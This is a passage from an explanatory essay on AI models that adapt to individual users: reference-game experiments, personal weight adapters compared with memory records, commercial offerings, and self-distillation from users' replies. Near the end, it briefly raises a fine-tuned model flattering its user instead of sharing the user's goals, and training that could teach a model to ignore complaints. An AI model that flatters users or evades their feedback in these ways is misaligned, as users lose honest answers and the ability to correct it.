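where KL is the average over the 50 photographs and R is the log-likelihood of the replayed examples. Each gradient step changes the weights in the direction that raises this total fastest, scaled by a learning rate of 0.0005.

The invented numbers show roughly how the terms compare. Tripling the utterance likelihood adds ln 3, or 1.10, and raising the contrastive likelihood from 0.40 to 0.71 adds 0.1 × 0.58, or 0.06. If every word in a ten-word caption shifted by 0.085 nats on the unseen pictures, the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.43. Leaving replay aside, the objective would still rise by 0.73. The KL term therefore discourages forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because a strong enough lesson from the partner can outweigh the penalty. The penalty also has no effect on the first step, when the two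 models are still identical.

### How much the penalty protects

Hawkins and colleagues tested the KL penalty by adapting the listener to one set of pictures and then measuring its accuracy on other sets, with descriptions from other speakers. They used 52 recorded games that people had played with easier sets, in which each picture showed a different kind of thing, because the shared model was already close to chance on the lookalike sets and had little accuracy to lose.

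Accuracy on the unseen sets fell by 10% without the KL penalty and by 2% with it. Both versions improved on the set they were adapting to, so the penalty did not prevent learning. Both also took the same small number of gradient steps, so limiting the number of steps was not enough to protect accuracy on the unseen sets.

A second analysis tracked the likelihood of particular captions during the game. The partner's preferred captions became more likely in every version. The shared model's original captions for unrelated pictures became less likely only when the researchers removed the KL term. Removing replay had a more local effect, replacing the model's original captions for the four game pictures with the partner's. It also reduced the listener's performance, though the evidence was weaker than for the contrastive term (p = 0.03 against p < 0.001). In the 2019 simulations, which used messages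 from games between people, replay had been the most helpful component, especially in the early rounds.

The 2% figure covers a fairly narrow case. The test pictures came from the same collection as the photographs used to calculate the penalty, so the experiment measured forgetting where the method was best prepared to prevent it. A captioning network also has few other abilities to lose, unlike a language model that can translate or write code. Researchers have since developed other ways to limit forgetting in such language models. And the loss came from a single 24-trial game, which is too short to show whether it would level off or keep growing over months with the same partner.

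### Tests with people

Hawkins and colleagues first recruited 54 pairs of people to play with the lookalike sets. The pairs were close to perfect throughout, and their messages became shorter. In the 2019 version of the experiment, people used an average of seven words per picture in the first round and three in the last.

Fifty-seven other people then described pictures to the adaptive listener. The researchers told them they would play with an artificial agent that was learning how they talk. Each person could send only one message per trial and waited five to ten seconds for an answer. The listener picked the right picture 37% of the time in the first round, when guessing would give 25%, and 93% of the time by the sixth. One speaker began with a full sentence about snow on the ground outside a window and by the third round typed only "snow".

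This is fast learning, since the listener had received only five descriptions of each picture when the sixth round began. But people understood each other's first descriptions almost perfectly, and the listener needed five rounds of training to approach that accuracy. Much of what it learned may have been ordinary English that any speaker would have used for those pictures, rather than one partner's habits.

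Changing the speaker would help to separate learning about the pictures from learning about the person. After a listener has adapted to one person's descriptions, the researchers could test it on a different person's descriptions of the same four pictures. If it did just as well, it would have learned the pictures, and if it did worse, it would have learned something about the first speaker. When Hawkins and colleagues tested adapted listeners with other speakers, they used only other pictures, which measures forgetting. The experiment lacks a comparison like Wang and colleagues' spliced pairs, described earlier.

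As the speaker, the adaptive model described pictures to 53 people. The pictures in each set were clearly different, because the aim was to see whether the model could use fewer words. Its only feedback was whether the listener picked the target. It trained on its own message after a correct choice and did not update its weights after an error. Its captions started out much longer than people's for the same kind of set, then became much shorter while accuracy stayed high. A non-adapting speaker's captions did not get shorter.

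High accuracy is less impressive here than in the listening task because the final labels were ordinary words. If a set contains a beach, a living room, some zebras and a video game, a stranger would also understand "beach". The model learned that a shorter description was enough, which is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it formed a convention specific to that listener. The model also learned only from success, so it had no direct way to find out which part of a description caused a failure.

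### Did the people adapt to the machine?

The listener's improvement might have come from the speakers adapting to it. In the ring kitchen, people gave way to self-play agents that did not change direction, and a person describing pictures might similarly try different words until the listener responds correctly.

To check this, Hawkins and colleagues tested the shared model, with its weights fixed, on the messages from the 57 games. Its accuracy stayed only slightly above chance in every round. It should have risen in later rounds if people had gradually discovered wording that an unadapted model could understand. The researchers also noticed that people seemed to shorten their messages only after the listener had begun to improve, and that the few speakers who changed their descriptions dramatically did worse than those who kept them consistent. The last observation is weak evidence, since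 people may have changed their descriptions because the listener kept failing.

In the offline test, the same words that worked with the updated listener mostly failed without the updates. This is good evidence that the updates helped in these games, but nobody talked to the fixed listener, so the test doesn't show how well people could have done with it.

A fixed listener has an advantage that the offline test leaves out. Like the stubborn partner in the lever game, it responds to the same words in the same way every time, so a speaker who finds a description that works can keep using it. Suppose that each new description has a 37% chance of working, and that the speaker repeats any description that has worked and otherwise tries a new one. The chance that the speaker has found a working description by the sixth round is

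1 − 0.63⁶ ≈ 0.94

That is as good as the adaptive listener's final score, even though the machine learned nothing. Real people would probably do much worse, because they don't search so systematically, and if the model confuses one picture with another, it may keep doing so under most descriptions. Still, the people in the recorded games had little reason to search, because their listener was already improving. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that some human adaptation is inevitable and recommended testing non-adaptive models in live games.

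In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people wrote instructions for an agent in a collaborative card game, and the agent trained on their feedback over 11 rounds of deployment. As a control, the researchers then retested the first agent alongside the last one, without telling people which they had. The first agent's accuracy had risen from 66.7% to 70.4% although it had not changed, while the last agent reached 83.6%. People's adaptation therefore accounted for 3.7 of the 16.9 points gained, or about a fifth.

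In two other experiments, the original model's performance rose even less between the start and end of the deployment. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, studied a tangram game in which a person could send several messages and the model had to select several figures. Their original model succeeded in 31% of games at the start and 33% when they redeployed it at the end, while the trained model reached 82%. People's instructions had become shorter and simpler by then, but this hadn't helped the original model. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) reversed the roles and studied a model that wrote instructions for people. Its first version did about equally well at the beginning and end of the deployment.

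These results make it less likely that human adaptation explains most of a 56-point gain. But each model in them learned from a pool of workers over many games, whereas the 2020 listener learned from one person in one sitting. A person who plays continuously with the same machine has more chance to learn its quirks.

Experiments with current models suggest that people can't always make up for a partner that fails to adapt. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, people paired with GPT-5 took turns with it describing ten tangrams. These pairs' accuracy rose from 54% to about 70% over five rounds, while the accuracy of human pairs rose from 81% to 93%. GPT-5's weights stayed fixed, so the gain combines whatever the people learned with whatever GPT-5 picked up from the text of earlier rounds. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues,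 2026), people described 12 baskets to GPT-5.2 in unrestricted conversation. Accuracy did not improve over four rounds, although the people used far more words and turns than they did with human partners.

However, baskets and tangrams are harder to describe than photographs. Zeng and colleagues criticise the 2020 task, arguing that its photographs are much more distinctive than their baskets. With easier pictures, people might more quickly find words that a fixed listener understands. A direct test would randomly assign people to an adaptive or a fixed listener in the same photograph game, without telling them which they had.

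What people believe about a machine may also affect how they talk to it. The speakers in the 2020 experiment knew that the agent was learning, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves and wait for it to catch up. They couldn't copy the agent's wording because it never said anything, but they probably would in a two-way conversation. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes three experiments by Dunn and Cai in which people typed descriptions for a partner presented as a computer or as a human. People used more redundant descriptions if their partner did, and to a similar extent with both kinds of partner. With an assistant that both talks and listens, it would therefore be harder to tell which side had adapted.

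### From four pictures to an assistant

The experiment shows that a model's weights can be updated in real time after every exchange, and that a behavioural penalty can greatly reduce the damage to other captions, but it used only one small architecture. Hawkins and colleagues did not know how best to apply the method to larger networks, or whether it would be better to change only some of the weights, such as those that represent individual words. They suggested letting the partner's identity control a low-rank change to the weights, much like today's personal LoRA adapters, and using lessons from many partners to improve the shared model.

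Later researchers have applied weight updates to more practical tasks. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares agents that learned from people by changing their weights with agents that kept what they had learned in their input. The weight-updated agents needed 62.6% fewer input tokens, or pieces of text, in writing tasks and 88.3% fewer in data visualisation. The basic idea therefore applies beyond small captioning networks, although these results provide little evidence about the objective that Hawkins and colleagues used.

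The game is also much simpler than everyday conversation. A message always refers to one of four visible pictures, the partner can't ask or answer questions, and the system receives the correct answer after every trial. The nurse's patient may ask for something out of sight, change the subject or accept the wrong bottle without comment. An assistant that trained on its own guess about what the patient meant could reinforce its mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that questions and corrections would provide richer evidence, but their method uses neither.

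Narrow training is a related limitation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) notes that most earlier adaptive systems learned one fixed task from data for that task. It instead trains a general language model on examples of convention formation from natural human conversations. The model got better at repeated reference games without training on them, which suggests that a model can learn to form conventions in general before it interacts with a particular partner.

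The strength of the KL penalty also affects how far the model generalises what it learns. A penalty that is too weak lets the partner's habits spread to unrelated pictures and people, while one that is too strong may stop the model from using a name it learned for one photograph on a very similar one. Hawkins and colleagues wanted conventions to carry over to new pictures and partners in proportion to their similarity to the original ones. A penalty averaged over random photographs doesn't specify that pattern, because it discourages change on a near-duplicate of the target as much as on an unrelated scene.

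A much simpler program might have done well in the same game. It could store each description with the correct picture and, for each new message, choose the picture whose stored descriptions shared the most words with it. That would be enough for a speaker who types "snow" four rounds in a row. Hawkins and colleagues compared their listener with a fixed model that had no access to earlier trials, so their results show that remembering the partner's words helps, but not whether the memory has to be in the weights.

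## Are new weights needed, or is a record of past exchanges enough?

A current language model can keep its earlier exchanges with a partner in its input. It can learn "back meds" without changing its weights by referring to the message in which the patient explained the phrase. The 2020 listener had no such record, because its captioning network received only a picture and the caption so far. Whether a record can replace weight updates depends on how well the model uses it. Early multimodal models, which take images as well as text, used such records much better as listeners than as speakers.

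*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five of these models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on the photograph game from the 2020 experiment. The weights stayed fixed, and the input contained the whole game so far. As listeners, the models received people's messages from 54 recorded games, and these messages became shorter over each game, as usual. GPT-4's accuracy rose over the game much as a human listener's does. The other models improved less, or only in simplified versions of the game.

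None of the five models became more efficient speakers on their own. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. When told to shorten their messages every trial, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words. A listener who had just learned that one photograph was "the tabby" might next have to work out that "striped pet" meant the same photograph. The models came close to human behaviour only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and to keep the shortest version for the rest of the game. That prompt spelled out the whole strategy for forming a convention and was useful only for this game.

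### Training a model to form conventions

Developers can instead teach the shared model this strategy once, before anyone uses it, so that it adapts to each partner through its input alone. Hua, Evan Wang and Artzi tried this in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, using the scripts of television series. The characters keep talking about the same people and things, and often mention them more briefly later.

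The researchers used software to find such chains of mentions in 2,000 scripts. From these they built pairs of possible continuations, one for the model to prefer and one to avoid. In 11,106 pairs, the preferred continuation used the short later mention from the script, and the other repeated the long first mention. Training on these pairs alone might teach a model to use short mentions even for things that have not yet been introduced. In another 10,135 pairs, the preferred continuation therefore gives the full description when something comes up for the first time.

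The model also learned to write a special marker just before mentioning something again, so it had to classify a thing as familiar or new before generating the words for it. While it learned the marker, training penalised changes in its other predictions, much as the KL penalty did in the 2020 method.

The researchers tested the result with a text-only game loosely based on Taboo. The speaker described everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them, and another model, GPT-4o mini, guessed. Over the game, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26%, their wording became more stable, and GPT-4o mini's guesses became more accurate. The researchers also compared the models with people, but excluded the 35.5% of human speakers whose wording was least consistent, because some had thought they were supposed to vary it. This weakens the comparison, since the human benchmark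 contains only people who settled on stable wording.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Saujas Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues train a speaker model through simulated games with a listener model, without recorded conversations. On each trial, the speaker produces four candidate descriptions of the target, and the listener guesses the target from each one. The speaker learns to prefer the shortest successful description over every candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

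Here is an invented example, in which several of the pictures show kites.

| Candidate description | Words | Guess in round one | Guess in round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a red kite above the beach with two children" | 9 | right | right |
| "red kite over the beach" | 5 | right | right |
| "red kite" | 2 | wrong | right |
| "kite" | 1 | wrong | wrong |

Training only for success doesn't reward a five-word description over a nine-word one, so the speaker can keep using the nine-word description, which works in every round. If training rewards only short messages, the best choice is always "kite", which never works. In both cases the speaker can ignore earlier rounds. With both criteria, the best description shrinks from five words in round one to two in round four, and the speaker has to use the record to estimate how much detail the listener still needs. The training never compares messages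 from different rounds. Messages get shorter because the listener model also reads the record and starts to interpret less explicit descriptions correctly, an ability that Hua and Artzi had already found in pretrained models.

The experiments supported this reasoning. Messages from the success-only speaker grew 7% longer over a game, while the cost-only speaker wrote short messages that often failed. The speaker trained on both criteria, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, then played with human listeners. Over a game, its messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams. Success rose by 27% for tangrams and by 15% or 16% for photographs (the paper's abstract and main text differ). When a picture came up for the last time, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison speakers, so practice alone is unlikely to fully explain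 their speed.

The speaker that used shorter names was less accurate overall than the success-only speaker, a difference that would matter more with medicine bottles than with photographs. As with the 2020 speaker, a stranger might have understood many of the short names too.

### Does shared history make a difference?

Wang and colleagues used their spliced pairs, or pseudo-pairs, to test whether two partners' wording depends on their shared history. Their human data came from an existing dataset of spoken games. Each board had 20 tangram pieces, some with the same shape in different colours. Players earned a point and swapped roles after a right choice, but lost two points and continued the round after a wrong one.

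GPT-5 can't click on pieces, so the researchers gave each one a two-letter tag and ended the session if the describing agent revealed the target's tag. They had also tried GPT-4o, which kept revealing the tags, and Llama 3.2 Vision, which could read them only 18.75% of the time.

When the algorithm splices two rounds, it also tries to match their number of turns and outcome. Both speakers have usually talked about the figure before, but never with each other, so their wording should overlap less if shared history shapes it.

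| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Length of a turn | about 7 tokens | about 59 tokens |
| Content words near the end, relative to the start | about 30% | about 90% |
| Turns with shared wording, real pairs | about one in five | 97.9% |
| Turns with shared wording, pseudo-pairs | very few | 98.2% |

Across all 21 human pseudo-pairs, only 14 expressions were shared, while GPT-5's overlap did not drop. One agent called a piece a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", while people used labels like "the batman".

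But this measure is fairly insensitive because the agents' messages are long. A turn counts as shared if it contains even one expression that both partners use. If each token had a 7% chance of belonging to such an expression, a seven-token turn would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.93⁷, or about 40%, and a 59-token turn with probability 1 − 0.93⁵⁹, or about 99%. With so little room above 98%, the measure could easily miss a small effect of shared history. When Wang and colleagues counted how much shared wording each round contained, the real agent pairs had modestly more than the pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds.

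The measures of effort are better evidence because they had plenty of room to change. People needed about five turns per success early on and about two by the middle of the game, while the agents needed about two throughout. The agents also failed more often in later rounds, so the growing record did not make them more reliable. Their sessions were short, with each piece coming up only 1.72 times on average, against 3.93 for people, but people already shortened their descriptions at the second mention and the agents hardly did.

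Two copies of GPT-5 also have less to agree on than two people, because they start with the same vocabulary and describe tangrams in much the same way. The study didn't pair people with agents, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to a partner who names things differently.

The result comes from one model, GPT-5 (August 2025), playing one game under instructions that didn't penalize long messages. GPT-5 did not form compact, pair-specific names on its own, but this doesn't show that a model needs new weights to do so, since the much smaller Gemma model learned to shorten its messages with its weights fixed during play. Newer models may behave differently, and researchers could run the same pseudo-pair test on them or on Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker.

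### Cost and speed

The model has to process the text in its input for every request. Changing the weights takes more computation at first but less afterwards. Gwern's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for a rough comparison. Calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards, so training on a token, which requires both, takes about three times as much as reading it.

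Suppose that a partner's record has L tokens. Reading it for N requests costs N × L, and training on it E times over costs 3 × E × L. The two are equal when

N = 3E

Ten passes of training on the record use as much compute as the new weights save over 30 requests, whatever the record's length. A busy user might make that many requests in a day.

This simple calculation overstates the case for new weights. Software can store the model's processed version of unchanged text and reuse it. If that cuts the cost of reading to a tenth, the break-even point rises to 300 requests. Retrieval reduces the cost further by adding only the relevant passages. The record also keeps growing, and retraining on all of it after each exchange would never recover its cost. Training only on the latest exchange is far cheaper but brings back the risk of forgetting.

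The savings can still be large for heavy users, as the token counts in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* suggest. Training an adapter for one person is a much smaller job than the fine-tuning that Fortune (2026) describes, in which companies train on thousands of examples at a cost that sometimes reaches millions of dollars.

An AI system learns faster from text in its input than from weight updates. If the patient explains "back meds" once, the explanation is available for the next message. Gwern, who argues for personal weight updates, concedes that fine-tuning on data works less well than putting the same data in the input. One known problem with fine-tuning is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. A model trained on "back meds means the Flexeril" might fetch the right bottle but be unable to say what the patient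 calls the Flexeril.

Gwern's explanation is that a model given ordinary training tends to memorise a fact along a single path from one kind of question to one answer. If a later question doesn't match that path, the model falls back on the answer it would have given before training. When the fact is in the input, the model can process it in many ways and is more likely to connect it with the question. Training on paraphrases and invented questions about the same fact can narrow the gap, but takes more computation per fact.

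### What a personal adapter learns

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, compared the two kinds of memory directly. They collected the web pages that 150 people in a German-language study had visited, using each person's Google search history. They trained a separate adapter on each person's pages and kept the shared model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, frozen. For retrieval, software found the five passages from the same pages that were most relevant to each question and placed them before it. The researchers tested the model with the adapter, with retrieval, with both and with neither.

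The adapters did learn from the text. An adapter improved the model's predictions by 0.380 nats per token on held-out pages from the same person, and by 0.273 on other people's pages. The difference of 0.107 nats, about 28% of the gain, was specific to the person.

The next test used 36 four-option general-knowledge questions that the participants had answered. The model had to pick the same answer as the person, right or wrong. On the researchers' main measure, it did so 33.7% of the time without the adapter and 32.9% with it, which is no reliable difference. The adapter made correct answers more probable, but where a person had chosen a wrong answer, it made that answer less probable. Retrieval added almost nothing, with or without the adapter.

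This is weak evidence against retrieval, because such a small model may be unable to use the passages. An earlier study by the same group combined retrieval with a larger model and did predict people's answers better than chance. Search histories also differ from conversations, because people forget much of what they look up and don't develop shared conventions with web pages. More generally, the experiment shows that a personal adapter can fit someone's data much better than the shared model does without being any better at predicting their answers.

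*User as Engram* (Bojie Li, 2026) separates the facts a model needs about a user from the skill of reasoning with them. A personal LoRA adapter puts both into one change that affects the whole model, and Li finds that facts stored this way contaminate unrelated text. Li instead stores the facts through small, local edits to the weights. By contrast, the methods that train models to form conventions put the skill into the shared weights, where everyone benefits from it, and leave each pair's particular names in the record.

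For some kinds of preference, the choice between new weights and a record may matter little for quality. Self-distillation can train a model to do about as well without a user's profile in its input as with it.

### Inspecting and deleting a memory

Mistakes are easier to find and correct in text than in weights. If a saved note gives the wrong name for a medicine, the patient or the nurse can read it and correct it. A mistake in the weights stays hidden until the model acts on it. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) describes a small experiment in which the author wore a camera and fine-tuned a model on automatic summaries of the recordings. The model learned some basic facts about the author's life, but it got a birthday wrong and made up names for real people.

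Deleting everything about a person is easy with either method, because the developer can delete the whole file or the whole adapter. Deleting a single fact is harder with an adapter. If the facts are stored as text, the developer can remove a line and be fairly sure that the model no longer has it. Removing a fact from an adapter usually means retraining it on a record without that fact, which is possible only if the developer has kept the record.

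For this reason, some researchers are trying to move more of a model's knowledge out of its weights. *Updates* (Artzi, 2026) describes language models that keep knowledge in an external store. Artzi's group found that this design naturally supported unlearning a fact and tracing an answer to its source. But the first version was brittle and had serious problems with scaling.

Personal weights also make testing harder. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that some technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. A developer that gives a million users their own adapters has a million slightly different models to check. Personal text can change a model's behaviour too, but a tester can read the text and run the same model without it.

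### What companies offer now

Today's big AI assistants mostly remember people by storing text about them. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto memory" that takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Li finds that most personalisation keeps facts about the user in a memory file or a searchable index.

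A few companies advertise models trained for one person. Personal AI's *Welcome to MODEL-1* promises "One Person, One AI" and contrasts this with a general, shared model. Another of the company's pages, *Train your own small language model*, describes individually trained personas that each have a separate memory bank. Both pages are the seller's own descriptions, and they don't show how much the training adds beyond the stored memories.

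Most of the money is going into models for organisations. Engram (2026) announced its launch in June with $98 million in funding and Microsoft, Notion and Harvey as early partners. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Engram's investors, the founders say they want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model has the knowledge of the company that an employee gains over several years.

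In practice, Engram also combines methods. Its work with Harvey, described in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, uses trained weights together with structured notes and document search. Some of the founders had earlier worked on Cartridges, a method that falls between text and weights. When a language model reads a document, it stores intermediate results that it consults while writing. Cartridges trains a compact version of these results on invented conversations about the documents, so the model can reuse it without rereading them. Cheng (2026), in *Engram*, a page from another investor, reports that the company uses as little as 1 to 10% of the tokens that frontier systems use, with equal or better results. An investor has reason to present the company favorably, but the figure fits the cost calculation above, since many employees can share the cost of one round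 of training.

Other companies provide the tools and let customers do the training. Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Customers can fine-tune it through the company's service, Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Arkolith's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Bets on Models Users Can Train* describes the company's strategy as a bet that models should learn some knowledge and preferences in their weights. River AI raised $1.1 billion to help enterprises customise open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B* (2026). An enterprise model that has learned a company's shared terms, such as "the Q3 deck", can still misunderstand what one employee means by "the short version".

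### The argument for personal weights

Gwern's *Guardian Angels* makes an unusually ambitious case for training a model on one person. The model would learn its user's values, preferences and way of thinking well enough to do most of their work the way they would. Gwern sees the inability to learn permanently as a central weakness of current assistants, and he considers an hour spent correcting a model with frozen weights to be lost.

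Gwern thinks saved notes aren't enough. Every added instruction takes up space in the input and may have unwanted effects. A lifetime of reading and correspondence won't fit there, and retrieval can't find something that nobody knows to search for. He also believes that text in the input mostly helps a model find a solution it learned in training, so more examples may not help if a person's habits are very different from anything in the training data. As evidence, he says that putting 100,000 tokens of his own writing into the input doesn't make a chatbot write like him.

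Gwern proposes dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on new text as it comes in. In *Dynamic Evaluation*, he traces the technique to work on recurrent networks by Mikolov and colleagues in 2010 and attributes its decline partly to a preference for models that are simple to deploy. The personal model would also ask its user questions when it was unsure and train on the answers, so that it made each mistake only once. Gwern thinks designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, because the price of computation will fall. In the summer of 2026, he was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text.

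Some objections concern feasibility. In the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels*, one reader doubted that anyone has online learning that can compete with frontier models, and added that companies would adopt it first if it existed, because many people would benefit from the same training. Another reader had tried to fine-tune models to match their own behaviour and found the results "always extremely biased". This reader saw no way to distinguish a model that shares its user's goals from one that flatters the user. This is one person's experience, but it points to a problem that a larger budget wouldn't solve.

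The best argument against personal weights starts from Gwern's own design. He recommends keeping a permanent log of everything the user and the model do, partly so that the user can move to a better shared model later. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained on, so each move requires training a new adapter from the log, whereas the new model can read the log immediately. The weights are therefore a temporary copy of the log. Models also learn a given fact more reliably from their input than from fine-tuning, so personal weights are worth training only if they lower running costs or capture something the model can't get from reading the log.

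Style may require new weights, because a person can't easily write down the rules of how they write. Habits that become visible only across thousands of exchanges may also require them, because that many exchanges won't fit in the input. "Back meds" probably doesn't, because one line of text is enough to explain it.

Gwern's example of 100,000 tokens doesn't settle whether text is enough, because he blames the failure partly on developers training chatbots to have one fixed personality. A model trained differently might imitate him well from the same text. A fair test would give one capable model a person's history as text, as new weights and as both, then measure how well each version interpreted that person's next requests. Repeating the test with a stranger's history would show how much of the benefit depended on the history being that person's own. Wigbels and colleagues' experiment has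 most of these parts, but it used quiz questions and a model that answered only about a third of them correctly.

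## Can a person's ordinary replies teach the model?

A model needs evidence of its mistakes, whether it stores its lessons in weights or in text. The listener in the photograph game received the correct answer after every trial, but an assistant rarely does, and asking people to rate every answer would interrupt them. People usually reply, though. They report that the code crashed, ask for the same email in a more formal tone, or repeat the question with more detail. Such replies carry implicit feedback, which is information a person gives about the quality of a response without rating it. If the patient says "no, the blue one", the nurse learns both that the bottle was wrong and which one was right.

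Chen and colleagues' tangram model learned from replies like these, and its success rate rose to 82%. Open conversation is harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of real chats. In training, they used the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, in addition to whether it was positive or negative. Adding the content improved results on the short questions of one benchmark but not on the longer, more complex questions of another.

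### Scoring an answer in hindsight

A language model can often act on a complaint immediately. If the user says an answer was too long, the model writes a shorter one, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make the improvement last through self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without some information the way it already responds with it. In this case, the information is the user's next message.

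Write x for the conversation so far, y for the model's answer and o for the user's next message. The training program records the probability that the model gave to each token of y. It then adds o to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and runs the same model over the same answer again to get a second set of probabilities. The model does not write a new answer. The score of token i is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

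Aᵢ = ln [ P(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before token i. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and tokens with positive scores more likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Here are two of the scores, with invented probabilities:

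| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |

The user complained about the whole answer, but training puts most of the penalty on the comma, where the model carried on instead of stopping. Training slightly reinforces the word "YES", which was fine. A thumbs-down for the whole answer would not have distinguished between the two.

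These scores are closely related to the KL divergence. Suppose that after "YES" the model would write a comma with probability 0.6, stop with probability 0.3 and write something else with probability 0.1, and that the reply changes these to 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. The average score, weighted by what the model would originally have written, is

0.6 × (−2.30) + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.1 × (−0.92) ≈ −1.14

and the KL divergence between the original and the hindsight probabilities is 1.14. Raising the average score therefore means moving the model towards its own hindsight behaviour. The 2020 listener used a KL penalty to stay close to its old behaviour, whereas this method uses a KL divergence to define the new behaviour. The program holds the hindsight probabilities fixed during each update. Otherwise training could also close the gap by teaching the model to ignore complaints.

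The target comes from the model itself, so it is usually close to what the model already does, which may also reduce forgetting. But the method works only as well as the model understands the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, a high total score means that the user values the answer. One assumption is that the model treats the reply as evidence according to Bayes' rule. If it did so literally, complaints would reinforce the behaviour the user objected to. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a wordy answer than after a bare "YES", so under Bayes' rule the complaint would make wordy answers more probable. The actual prompt avoids this by telling the model to use the message as guidance.

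### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the method on conversations from many users. They used about 50,000 user replies from 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected because it contains feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the models in the experiment learned from complaints about other models' answers.

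The table gives benchmark scores before and after training for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions. The ArenaHard prompts are difficult maths and coding tasks, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
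| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-distillation | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, perhaps because a smaller model interprets replies less reliably. Two Olmo models with 7 billion weights improved slightly or stayed the same on every test.

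Plain supervised fine-tuning did far more damage. It trains the model to reproduce the logged answers, whether or not the user liked them. Users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, and many answers came from a model weaker than Qwen3-4B. The comparison therefore shows that copying these logs is harmful, but it does not show that fine-tuning on good answers would be harmful. It was mainly meant to check that the gains came from the users' replies and not from imitating GPT-4.

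WildFeedback contains only about 3% of WildChat. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for WildFeedback, and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6. A model can still learn from unselected conversations, but selecting those with feedback helps.

### Learning the preferences of one simulated user

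A developer can also run this method live with one user, updating the weights after every small batch of exchanges. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They gave Qwen3-8B a profile, such as a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing, and had it reply to summaries by Qwen3-4B, which had no access to the profile. After training on the replies, Qwen3-4B summarised new texts, and Qwen3-8B chose between these summaries and the untrained model's.

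The trained model won over 85% of the comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. Each batch contained 16 interactions, so the first result took about three weight updates. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, a copy of Qwen3-4B that had the profile in its prompt. This doesn't settle whether personal weights are better than a record, because the copy had a short description of the preference and not the user's actual replies.

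In another test, the researchers reversed the profile after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. They also trained Qwen3-8B for 1,500 interactions and introduced a new preference every 500, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user and judge. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. However, the researchers had chosen compatible preferences. Their profiles included a dislike of emojis, filler praise and heavy formatting, and a move towards plain, direct answers would help with all three, so learning the later preferences may have reinforced the earlier ones.

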